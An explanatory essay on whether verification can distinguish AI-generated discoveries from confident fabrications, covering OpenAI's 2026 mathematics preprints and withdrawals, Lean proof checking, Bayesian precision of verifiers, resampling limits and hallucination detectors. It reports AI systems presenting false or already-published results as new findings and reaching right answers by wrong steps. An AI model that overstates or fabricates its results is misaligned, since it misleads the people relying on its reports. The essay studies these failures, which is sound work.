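# Can verification separate AI discoveries from confident fabrications?

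## What would a verification step have to do?

Generative AI systems, chiefly large language models like those behind ChatGPT, now write mathematical proofs, programs, designs for molecules and explanations of experimental data. Some of what they write is true and previously unknown, and some is false. A person, a program or a laboratory instrument can do the verification, which means telling which is which.

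A batch of papers that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, posted on 6 October 2026 illustrates the difficulty: 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 open problems in mathematics. One 199-page manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of width 1. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of this strip. The new proof shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry excludes zeros from an eighth of the strip on each side. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8).

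OpenAI withdrew another manuscript in the batch, "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", and two others a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

A wrong sign changes one character and leaves the surrounding wording intact, so a reader cannot detect it from wording or tone. The two cases differed in evidence outside the prose. The zeta result came with a version in Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which a computer checks every step, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. The withdrawn papers had no Lean code. The two cases may also have differed in effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent,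 2026) reported that most results in the release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, while OpenAI says that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure. A reader cannot detect that difference from the papers' style either.

### Where the text comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such steps:

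p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The first and longest stage of training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this product is high for existing text, most of it written by people. The formula has no term for truth, which affects the result only indirectly. People who write often about a subject mostly get its basic facts right, so the likely continuation of "the capital of France is" is also the correct one. Where the training text is thin, or where nobody has yet answered the question, the same computation still returns a likely continuation that looks like an answer.

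Developers then train the model further with rewards. In one method, human raters mark the answers they prefer. In another, which suits mathematics and programming, a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that such training closes the gap. It argues that human rating improves the style and surface reliability of answers, and that rewarding correct final answers leaves the steps in between unexamined, though models do reach right answers by wrong steps. It also cites experiments in which benchmark scores rose even when the rewards were random or penalised correct answers, so a rising score is weak evidence that the reward taught the model to be right. A trained model can still be right, as the zeta proof shows, but its training does not guarantee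 that any particular output is correct, and theorists have proved limits on how far training can remove false outputs.

The same process produces both the errors and the discoveries. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model combined existing ideas from several branches of mathematics, without any genuinely new technique, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. An invented reference also combines familiar elements, such as a surname common in the field, a real journal and a plausible title. A model that could only repeat passages from its training data would neither invent references nor disprove conjectures.

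### Terms

A *fabrication* is a false or unsupported output presented as fact. Much of the literature calls it a "hallucination", and some authors prefer "confabulation". A *novel output* is a claim, proof, design or program that is in neither the training data nor the published record. A *candidate* is a generated output that no one has checked yet. A *verifier* is any procedure, person or instrument that accepts or rejects candidates. This definition is deliberately broad and includes the proof assistant Lean, a human referee, and the model itself when someone asks it whether it is sure. *Grounding* means tying an output to something outside the model, such as a document, a computation or a measurement.

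Every verifier checks an exact *specification*, such as a statement, a test or a score, which may differ from what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about Lean, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a short statement that looks like the theorem and that Lean accepts as well-formed. But it ranges over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and Lean will never accept a proof of it. This mistake only wastes effort. It is worse when the formal statement is easier to prove than the intended one, because a valid proof can then pass without establishing the intended result. OpenAI's release included 290 results with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38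 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI only supplied the code to go with the papers and had never claimed that it stated their main theorems.

*Abstention* is declining to answer, or returning "uncertain" in place of a verdict. Both people and models do it. A verifier that must always say yes or no has to guess when it can't check the work. When Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the same blogger to look at 13 million lines of Lean containing a proof of Fermat's theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claim about the work until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

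### True, new, supported, important

A referee who writes "correct" on a manuscript has answered one of at least four questions about a claim: whether it is true, whether it is new, whether the source or evidence offered for it supports it, and whether it matters. Claims meet some of these criteria and fail others more often than one would think.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of those problems, showed that the model had found solutions that were already published, as Live in the Future (2026) recounts. The solutions were true and had good published support, but they were not new. A result can also be only partly new. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026),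 experts complained that two OpenAI results from that August drew on earlier ideas without proper citation. The company responded to this complaint about credit by saying that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates.

The withdrawn manuscripts had the opposite fault: whatever their arguments were, nobody had published them before, and they failed.

A claim can also be true without being well supported. Cornelio and colleagues recall the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams, who in 1924 claimed to have confirmed gravitational redshift, the stretching of light as it climbs out of a gravitational field. The effect is real, and general relativity predicts it, but Adams's measurements and theoretical assumptions were flawed, and critics held the episode against Einstein for decades. Conversely, a claim can rest on a source that exists but is unreliable.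 A team led by the medical researcher Weikuan Gu asked ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, questions drawn from 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Checking only that the cited papers existed would have missed the problem. A retracted paper is not necessarily wrong throughout, but its publisher no longer stands behind it.

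A result can be true, new and well supported without being important. The product of two random fifty-digit numbers is true, almost certainly new, and fully supported by the arithmetic, but no one will ever want it. No instrument measures importance, and specialists judge it partly by what they have worked on. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing theorist Yuen (2026) wrote that he felt the importance of one batch of AI results "in my bones", but he had never heard of the Jacobian conjecture until someone disproved it in the same period. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, called the unit-distance result the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Leech and colleagues rate the zeta result's significance, practical use and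 originality separately. They call its significance unprecedented, see no practical use for it, and relay the verdict "nothing much" on its originality, since the zeta paper presents its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

### Why a new claim is harder to check

If a model gives the boiling point of ethanol, anyone can check the answer in a handbook. Looking up a new claim, such as a theorem, can't show whether the model discovered it or made it up, because the claim would be missing from the literature either way.

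The record is also incomplete. Bloom's database marked the ten Erdős problems "open". Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* notes that this label reflected Bloom's own awareness of the literature. It was natural to read it as "unsolved".

The verifier of a new claim has to work from the claim itself, by following the derivation, running the program or taking the measurement. How hard this is depends on the claim. Factors of a large number, for example, are much easier to check than to find. Trial division finds the factors of 10,403 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, and succeeds at the twenty-sixth, 101. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 101 by 103, and the result doesn't depend on who proposed the factors or how sure they sounded. If the two prime factors have a hundred digits each, trial division needs more than 10⁹⁶ attempts,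 while long multiplication needs about ten thousand products of single digits. Cleverer methods shorten the search a great deal, but checking still takes far less work.

Several of the early successes of AI in mathematics relied on this gap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, gives AlphaTensor and FunSearch as examples. AlphaTensor looked for faster ways to multiply matrices and kept only candidates whose algebra was valid. In FunSearch, a language model proposed programs, and a second program ran and scored them. The generator could be wrong most of the time because each mistake was easy to discard.

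Most mathematics does not come in this form. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, about a fifth, as settled by a counterexample, a single object that someone can hope to inspect. Most of the others are general statements, which require checking a long argument. OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on ten research-level problems that its model had attempted, that correctness in such specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review.

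Checking some claims is no easier than finding them. If a model proposes a route through fifty cities, adding up fifty distances is enough to confirm that it is under 5,000 kilometres, but confirming that no shorter route exists means ruling out about 3 × 10⁶² others. A clever method can rule them out in large groups, but finding the shortest route takes the same work. For claims about slow processes in the world, checking is harder than making the claim. A model can write in a few seconds that a drug delays dementia by ten years, but the trial to test it would take more than ten years.

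Candidate discoveries are now harder to verify than to produce, and the low price of producing them keeps adding to the number that need checking. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that generated complete research papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Cory-Wright points out in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review do not speed up to match.

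### The available checks

Ordered from those inside the model to those that touch the physical world, the main checks are these:

1. The model's own judgement. Someone asks the model how confident it is, compares its answers over repeated attempts, or examines its internal activity. Nothing outside the model enters.
2. Literature search. A person or program compares the claim with published documents. This bears on whether the claim is new and whether its sources support it, and on truth only at second hand.
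3. Proof checkers. Software such as Lean goes through every logical step of a proof in a formal language. It establishes the specification, and is silent on newness and importance.
4. Referees, human or AI. They read the argument and can form a view on all four properties, with the usual fallibility of readers.
5. Running code. Tests, scoring programs and simulations show what a candidate does on the inputs tried. A program can run without complaint and still, as Kong and colleagues warn, implement the wrong algorithm.
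6. Laboratory experiments. Someone makes the material or gives the drug, and measures what happens.

The checks are ordered by their distance from the model, which does not match their strength. Ding and colleagues rank verification signals by how much trust they deserve, with formal proof checkers at the top, above executable tests and physical measurement, and human judgement and model opinion in the lowest band. But a proof checker needs axioms, and the natural sciences have no agreed set. Cornelio and colleagues note that quantum mechanics and gravity are not consistent with each other. The strongest check is therefore unavailable for most of what scientists want to know. Builders of AI research systems also don't always use the checks that are available. Among 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% reported any method for checking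 that their results were new. The second figure is rough because the sample is small and the survey's coders agreed less well on novelty checks than on code release.

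## How accurate must a check be before its approvals can be believed?

How much to trust an approval depends on the verifier's error rate and on the share of candidates that are correct. The two matter equally, but the second is easier to forget.

Let p be the *base rate*, the share of candidates that are correct before any check. The *true-positive rate*, r, is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the *false-positive rate*, δ, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A reader of approved results wants to know the *precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

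Precision follows from the other three. A candidate picked at random has probability p of being correct, and a correct candidate has probability r of passing, so the chance of picking a correct candidate that passes is r·p. By the same reasoning, the chance of picking a wrong one that passes is δ·(1 − p). Everything the verifier accepts falls into one of these two groups, so

precision = r·p / (r·p + δ·(1 − p))

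This is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 10 are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts 9 correct proofs and about 50 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, is about 15%. A user who mistook the 95% rejection rate for wrong proofs for the precision would overestimate it by a factor of six. Accepting all 10 correct proofs would raise the precision only to 17%. Cutting the acceptance rate for wrong proofs to 0.1% would raise it to about 90%, because the verifier would accept about one wrong proof along with the nine correct ones.

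With the true-positive rate held at 90%, precision varies like this:

| False-positive rate | Half of candidates correct | 1 in 10 correct | 1 in 100 correct | 1 in 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 67% | 15% | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

A verifier can therefore do very well on textbook exercises, where a good model is often right, and be nearly useless on open problems, even if its error rates stay the same. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports the same effect in software that detects AI-written essays. One detector's positive results are right 16% or 95% of the time, depending only on what share of the essays came from AI.

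By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted candidate is correct equal the odds before the check multiplied by r/δ. In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and r/δ is 18, so the odds after acceptance are 18 to 99. Reaching 90% precision from the same starting odds would take a ratio of 891. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies this ratio to the persuasiveness of AI output. If true and false claims are equally persuasive, the ratio is 1, and a claim's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is true.

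Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. In the example, a verifier that rejects everything is right 99% of the time, while the one with the 5% false-positive rate is right only 95% of the time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose instead setting a limit on the share of correct candidates lost, then rejecting as many wrong ones as possible. They measure the experts' workload by the number of accepted candidates they must read for each correct one, which is 1 divided by the precision. In the example, that is 6.5 proofs at a 5% false-positive rate and 1.1 at 0.1%.

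### Adding a second check

One remedy is to add a second verifier and keep only the proofs that pass both. Suppose the second has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, so that a wrong proof that passed the first check is no more likely than any other wrong proof to pass the second. Of the roughly 50 wrong proofs, about 2.5 survive, along with about 8 of the 9 correct ones. Precision rises to about 77%, but one more discovery is lost. If the second verifier instead accepts exactly what the first accepted, precision stays at 15%. If it stops half of the remaining wrong proofs, precision rises to about 25%.

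Real verifiers share some of their errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%, but models share many more errors on other tasks. Whether extra checks help therefore has to be measured.

Many systems take a majority vote over several verdicts instead of requiring all of them to agree. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived that when a system can draw unlimited candidates, extra votes lower precision if they lower r/δ, meaning that they multiply the acceptance of wrong answers by more than that of correct ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a single verdict accepted 51% of wrong answers and 93% of correct ones. A majority of nine verdicts accepted 53% and 96%, so voting did not improve precision.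 On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised that of correct ones. Voting reinforces the verdict that most judges already favor, and on MATH-500 most of them accepted many of the same wrong answers.

### The contamination trap

The base rate also changes as a search goes on. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that repeatedly generates candidates, checks them, stores those that pass and retrains on the store. The system finds the easy results first. After that, more and more of its correct output repeats what it already has, while it keeps generating wrong candidates. Even with a small false-positive rate, the store can then gain errors faster than discoveries. *NOVA* calls this a contamination trap.

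For a single round, let M be the probability that a generated candidate is both correct and new, and U the probability that it is wrong. The rest of the probability belongs to correct results that the system already holds. As before, r is the true-positive rate, here for new correct results, and δ is the false-positive rate. On average each candidate adds r·M discoveries and δ·U errors to the store, so the share of errors among the new entries is

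δ·U / (r·M + δ·U)

Let f be the largest share of errors that the system's operators will tolerate. Keeping the fraction at or below f requires

δ ≤ r·M·f / (U·(1 − f))

Consider a verifier that accepts 90% of correct results (r = 0.9), where one error in ten new entries is tolerable (f = 0.1) and 99% of the system's output is wrong (U = 0.99). At the start every correct result is new, so M = 0.01, and the verifier may accept at most 0.10% of wrong candidates. Later, when nine-tenths of the system's correct outputs repeat results it has already found, M falls to 0.001 and the limit falls to 0.010%. If the operator keeps the old verifier, which accepts 0.1% of wrong candidates, the next 100,000 candidates yield about 90 discoveries and 99 errors, so more than half of the new entries are wrong even though the verifier is as accurate as before.

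A stricter check usually takes more effort. Avestimehr and colleagues sketch a case in which the false-positive rate falls as a power of the effort spent on each candidate. If doubling the effort halves the rate, then a tenfold stricter limit takes ten times the effort per candidate. Each discovery also takes ten times as many candidates as before, so the total checking effort per discovery rises a hundredfold. The power law is an assumption, and the increase would be much smaller in a field where stricter checks take little extra effort.

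The limit on δ rests on several simplifications. The model assumes that candidates are drawn independently from one distribution and that the verdicts are independent too. Every new correct result has the same chance of passing, and each is rare enough that it almost never appears twice in a round. Every candidate is clearly right or wrong, which fits theorems better than theories. Independence matters less here than for a second check, because the average number of errors per round would be the same without it. But shared weaknesses would cluster the errors, so one blind spot in the verifier might let through fifty variants of the same mistake at once.

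The trap is avoidable, because a better generator, or an expert who points the system at a new area, can raise M again, and fewer wrong candidates lower U. A system whose verifier has no false positives is not subject to the trap. Avestimehr and colleagues count proof checkers as such verifiers, relative to the formal statement being checked. Wrongly rejecting correct results only slows a system down, whereas wrongly accepted results stay in its store and go into its training.

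### Trying again until something passes

Generating more candidates can't fully make up for a low base rate when the verifier is imperfect. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a system can make a thousand attempts and submit one that passes. Many researchers hoped this method would let weak models match strong ones, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that an imperfect verifier puts a ceiling on it. More attempts make it more likely that at least one is correct, but they don't change the share of passing answers that are correct.

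Iyengar later put this into an exact formula. If a system makes N independent attempts at a problem and submits a random one of those that pass, then

chance of submitting a correct answer = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where s = r·p + δ·(1 − p) is the chance that a single attempt passes. The bracket approaches 1 as N grows, so the whole expression approaches the precision and stops there. With the rates of the first example (1%, 90% and 5%), a hundred attempts include at least one correct answer 63% of the time, yet the submitted answer is correct only 15% of the time. After a thousand attempts a correct answer is almost certainly in the pile, and the chance of submitting one is still 15%.

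Iyengar reports that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given thousands of attempts at each of 128 competition problems, produced a correct answer at least once for 98% of them. Its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) concludes that the 98% figure is what a system could achieve with a sound verifier, which most fields do not have.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how far repeated attempts can raise accuracy on short programming tasks. They used the tasks' original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models failed the larger set more often than those written by stronger models. In many cases, the stronger model's first attempt was correct more often than the weaker model's passing programs, so the weaker model could not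 match it with any number of attempts.

They also found that further attempts can do harm. When a wrong program that passes does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. Although each attempt is independent of the last, a rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and programs that pass on hard tasks are more often wrong. In their illustrative model, which uses values observed for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the language model is right on them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it is right on them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so a passing program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. One rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and two raise it to 97%.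 By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely wrong than right. Open problems that people have failed to solve for decades are hard tasks from the first attempt.

The false-positive rate also depends on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who mostly measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. If it is right 90% of the time, tests that accept 31% of its wrong programs still give a precision of 97%. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time, a false-positive rate of 1.5% gives a precision of 88%. Approvals become less reliable when a strong model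 is used on problems where it is seldom right, because its base rate drops and there is no reason to expect its mistakes to become easier to catch.

Some systems submit the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random one that passed. The ceiling is then the precision among top-scoring candidates, which may be higher or lower than the precision among all candidates that passed. In Iyengar's data, selection by one combined score gave correct answers for 86% to 93% of the MATH-500 problems, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, selection by the same score was correct only 43% of the time, less often than selection by a single judge's verdict.

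### Measuring the error rates

This arithmetic needs values for r and δ, which can't be estimated from the verifier's approvals alone. Estimating them requires testing the verifier on candidates whose status is already known. *Phantom Evidence* recommends using negative controls, which are samples known to lack the thing sought, to measure how often the procedure reports finding it anyway.

Problems with known answers are one source of such material. Nie and colleagues assembled correct and incorrect proofs, hid the reference solutions from the verifiers, and set each verifier's cut-off so that it rejected at most 5% of the correct proofs. On research-level problems, a vote of sixteen verdicts by the model gpt-oss-120b still accepted 64% of the wrong proofs. Their own method, in which the model first proposes specific errors and then checks whether each is real and fatal, accepted 42%, or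 38% after further training. If one candidate in a hundred were correct, only about 2.5% of the proofs accepted at that 38% rate would be correct. They deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems too hard for a verifier, so today's best models should do better. However, they picked the cut-offs on the same proofs that they scored, which makes the results look better than they should.

Where there is no answer key, researchers plant errors in sound work and count how many a verifier finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems combined found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. But the score of 71 depends partly on how hard Litvak made the errors to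 find. The models caught the first, basic set too easily for the test to be useful, and only deleting text made it difficult.

A catch rate also doesn't show how often a reviewer objects to sound work. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were right. A reviewer that objects to everything will catch many errors but approve nothing. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms by running twelve AI reviewers on clean copies of 30 papers as well as on copies with 357 planted errors. Most of the reviewers had a false-positive rate below 10%, but that rate measures false alarms about sound work, not the missed errors that end up on a list of approved discoveries.

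Even copies without planted errors contain real mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scores reviews only against planted errors, so a reviewer who correctly spots a flaw that was already there is counted as raising a false alarm. The planted errors need checking too, since an altered assumption may be harmless. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand to confirm that they were errors.

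These tests are too small to show that a verifier's false-positive rate is low enough. If a verifier rejects all of n wrong candidates, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. A verifier that rejects all 100 wrong candidates in a test could therefore have a rate of 3%, and if one candidate in a hundred is correct, that could mean a precision of 23%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 wrong candidates and rejecting them all, and the stricter limit in the contamination example requires about 30,000.

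Planting more errors would not help if their mix differs from that of real errors. In the astrophysics papers of Zubeldia and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code, working from detailed instructions, caught 91% of the numerical errors, 27% of the citation errors and 61% of errors overall. The overall figure comes from a test with about equal numbers of four error types. If 70% of real errors were in citations and the rest were spread evenly over the other types, the same agent would catch about 40%. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows the real mix, as do Zubeldia and colleagues.

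Planted errors also tend to leave traces. If someone flips a sign in one equation of a finished paper, the next line still follows from the old sign. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that a program can catch this by checking the algebra, without understanding the physics. A writer who gets a sign wrong by accident carries it forward, so the later lines agree with it. *FLAWS* (2025) tried to imitate this by having a model undermine one of a paper's central claims and adjust several passages to match. That removes the easiest clues, but a model still made the error on request. The mistakes in an AI-written proof of an open problem are ones the generator failed to notice, and a similar model checking the proof may miss them too.

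## Can a model tell its own correct ideas from its fabrications?

The easiest way to verify a claim is to have the model that produced it check it, which takes only some extra computation. This can work only if a fabrication leaves some trace in the model's behavior or internal numbers that a correct answer does not. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) distinguishes confidence, which is a property of a single answer, from consistency, which takes at least two answers to measure.

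### Confidence in a single answer

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is of an answer. The confidence it states is also generated text, and is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about nine in ten of the answers it marks "90%" are right. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers, but a model that passes may still be badly calibrated on open problems.

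A program can instead read the probabilities that the model computed for the tokens it wrote. These depend on wording as well as content. If a model gives a probability of 30% each to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each answer looks doubtful, although the model has given the same city 90% in total. Length also lowers the probability of an answer. A proof of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has an overall probability of about 0.004%, so programs usually average over the tokens. But an average can hide a single doubtful token. If a minus sign in that proof had a probability of only 50%, the average would fall from 99% to 98.9%. Looking for the lowest single probability would catch that sign, but not a wrong sign that the model wrote with 99% probability. Ermilova and colleagues add that raw probabilities tend to be miscalibrated, especially after the training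 that teaches a model to follow instructions.

Another method, called P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token "True".

### Agreement among repeated answers

A model picks each token partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D.

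Their method draws several answers, ten in the main tests, and sorts them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each one implies the other. The *semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

The sum runs over the groups c, and p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the answers that fall into that group.

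Suppose ten answers are all worded differently, and six name G12C while four name G12D. The semantic entropy is then SE = −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. If all ten name G12C, SE is 0. Entropy computed over the exact wordings would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30 in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. A system can decline to answer whenever the semantic entropy exceeds some limit.

Researchers compare such checks by AUROC, the probability that a check ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy scored 0.79, P(True) 0.70, and entropy calculated without regard to meaning 0.69. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old. Semantic entropy also raised false alarms. For example, a model was asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital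 service. It answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, and the grouping program treated these as different answers.

A more serious difficulty for discoveries is that judging ideas by agreement between a model's attempts penalizes rare ones. If a model finds the right argument once in a hundred attempts, the other ninety-nine disagree with it. That is why the small model's most common answer in Iyengar's data was so often wrong, even on problems it had solved at least once.

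Long texts are also hard to compare. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, turned each claim into questions, and sampled new answers to those questions. A proof is harder to split this way because each step depends on earlier ones, and two valid proofs of the same theorem may share almost no steps.

### The error made every time

If all ten answers about sotorasib wrongly name G12D, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

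Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how other checks cope with such errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and fifteen further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They tested four small open models on a set of trivia questions and a set of science questions, with these AUROC scores:

| Check | Errors that vary between samples | Errors made every time |
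|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result for semantic entropy nearly follows from the definition. The model repeats these errors every time, but some of its correct answers vary, so the check often rates the correct answers as more likely to be wrong. The result for token probability is more informative. A wrong answer that a model gives every time tends to have a high probability, so this check did little better than chance and sometimes worse.

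Bigger models made fewer of the errors that vary between attempts. But on the science questions, the number of errors repeated on every attempt stayed level or rose slightly as the models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If that trend continues, these checks will miss a larger share of a better model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

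### Probes on internal activations

A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, for each token it processes. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the activations behind answers already marked right or wrong. It can detect signals that do not show in the text. The probes in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, and they did best of the checks that used a single model. They still performed worse on errors the model made every time, which suggests that its activations hold too little information about those errors. Adding a second model that processed the first model's answer, with another probe on the second model's activations, recovered part of the lost performance.

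Probes need labeled examples, which are scarce for open problems, and what they learn may not carry over to new subjects. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar classifier and found that it did worse when its training questions came from a different source than its test questions.

Ermilova and colleagues train their detector against a larger "expert" model, counting a token as correct if the expert's answer has the same token in the same position. The detector's scores improved the detection of wrong answers most clearly for medical questions and short programs, and less consistently for mathematics. This standard makes sense for questions the expert can answer, but a correct idea that the expert would never have written would look untrustworthy.

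There is also a practical obstacle, because the companies behind the strongest models rarely let outsiders see the activations. Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis found in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* that 34 of 50 published detection methods used only the model's output, and they think this lack of access is probably why.

### Asking the model to look again

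Experiments in 2023 and 2024 mostly found that models gained little from rechecking their own answers unless something outside the model, such as a test result, showed where the error was. One might expect a larger gain, since people find mistakes when they reread their own work and checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

More recent models do benefit somewhat from checking their own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models attempt 86 problems eight times each. The problems came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini found a correct answer at least once on 47 problems, and when it had to choose among its own eight answers, it chose correctly on 36. Jain calculates that it recovered 36% of the possible gain from the extra attempts. This implies that a single attempt would have solved about 30 problems, so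 checking gained about 6 out of a possible 17. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Jain also reports that the gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it was larger for the model that was better at finding answers, but two model families are weak evidence of a trend.

Solving a problem and refuting a wrong solution are also different skills. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, 2025) tests models on incorrect competition programs for which human experts had found a counterexample, an input that makes the program fail. OpenAI's o3-mini found one for fewer than 9% of the programs, even though it could run code and its rating suggested that it could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch. The 9% is out of date because o3-mini is far behind today's models, but the result still shows that one can't infer a model's ability to check solutions from its ability to solve problems.

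Training a model specifically to check work has had modest effects where researchers isolated them, as in the proof-checking experiment by Nie and colleagues. Better results would not contradict the earlier experiments, because the model still receives outside feedback during training, through rewards based on known answers or human grading. How well the skill transfers to unsolved problems is a separate question.

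Repeated revision can also make a model's claims less reliable. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that every model tested had a higher *false discovery rate* (the share of accepted claims that are false) after refining its own claims over several rounds. A plausible explanation is that revision removes a false claim's visible flaws without correcting the claim itself.

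### When the verdict is "uncertain"

That benchmark mainly tested a more elaborate setup, in which several AI agents propose a claim, criticize it and try to refute it. The tests covered biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments, and judgements of whether scientific ideas were new. They used five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

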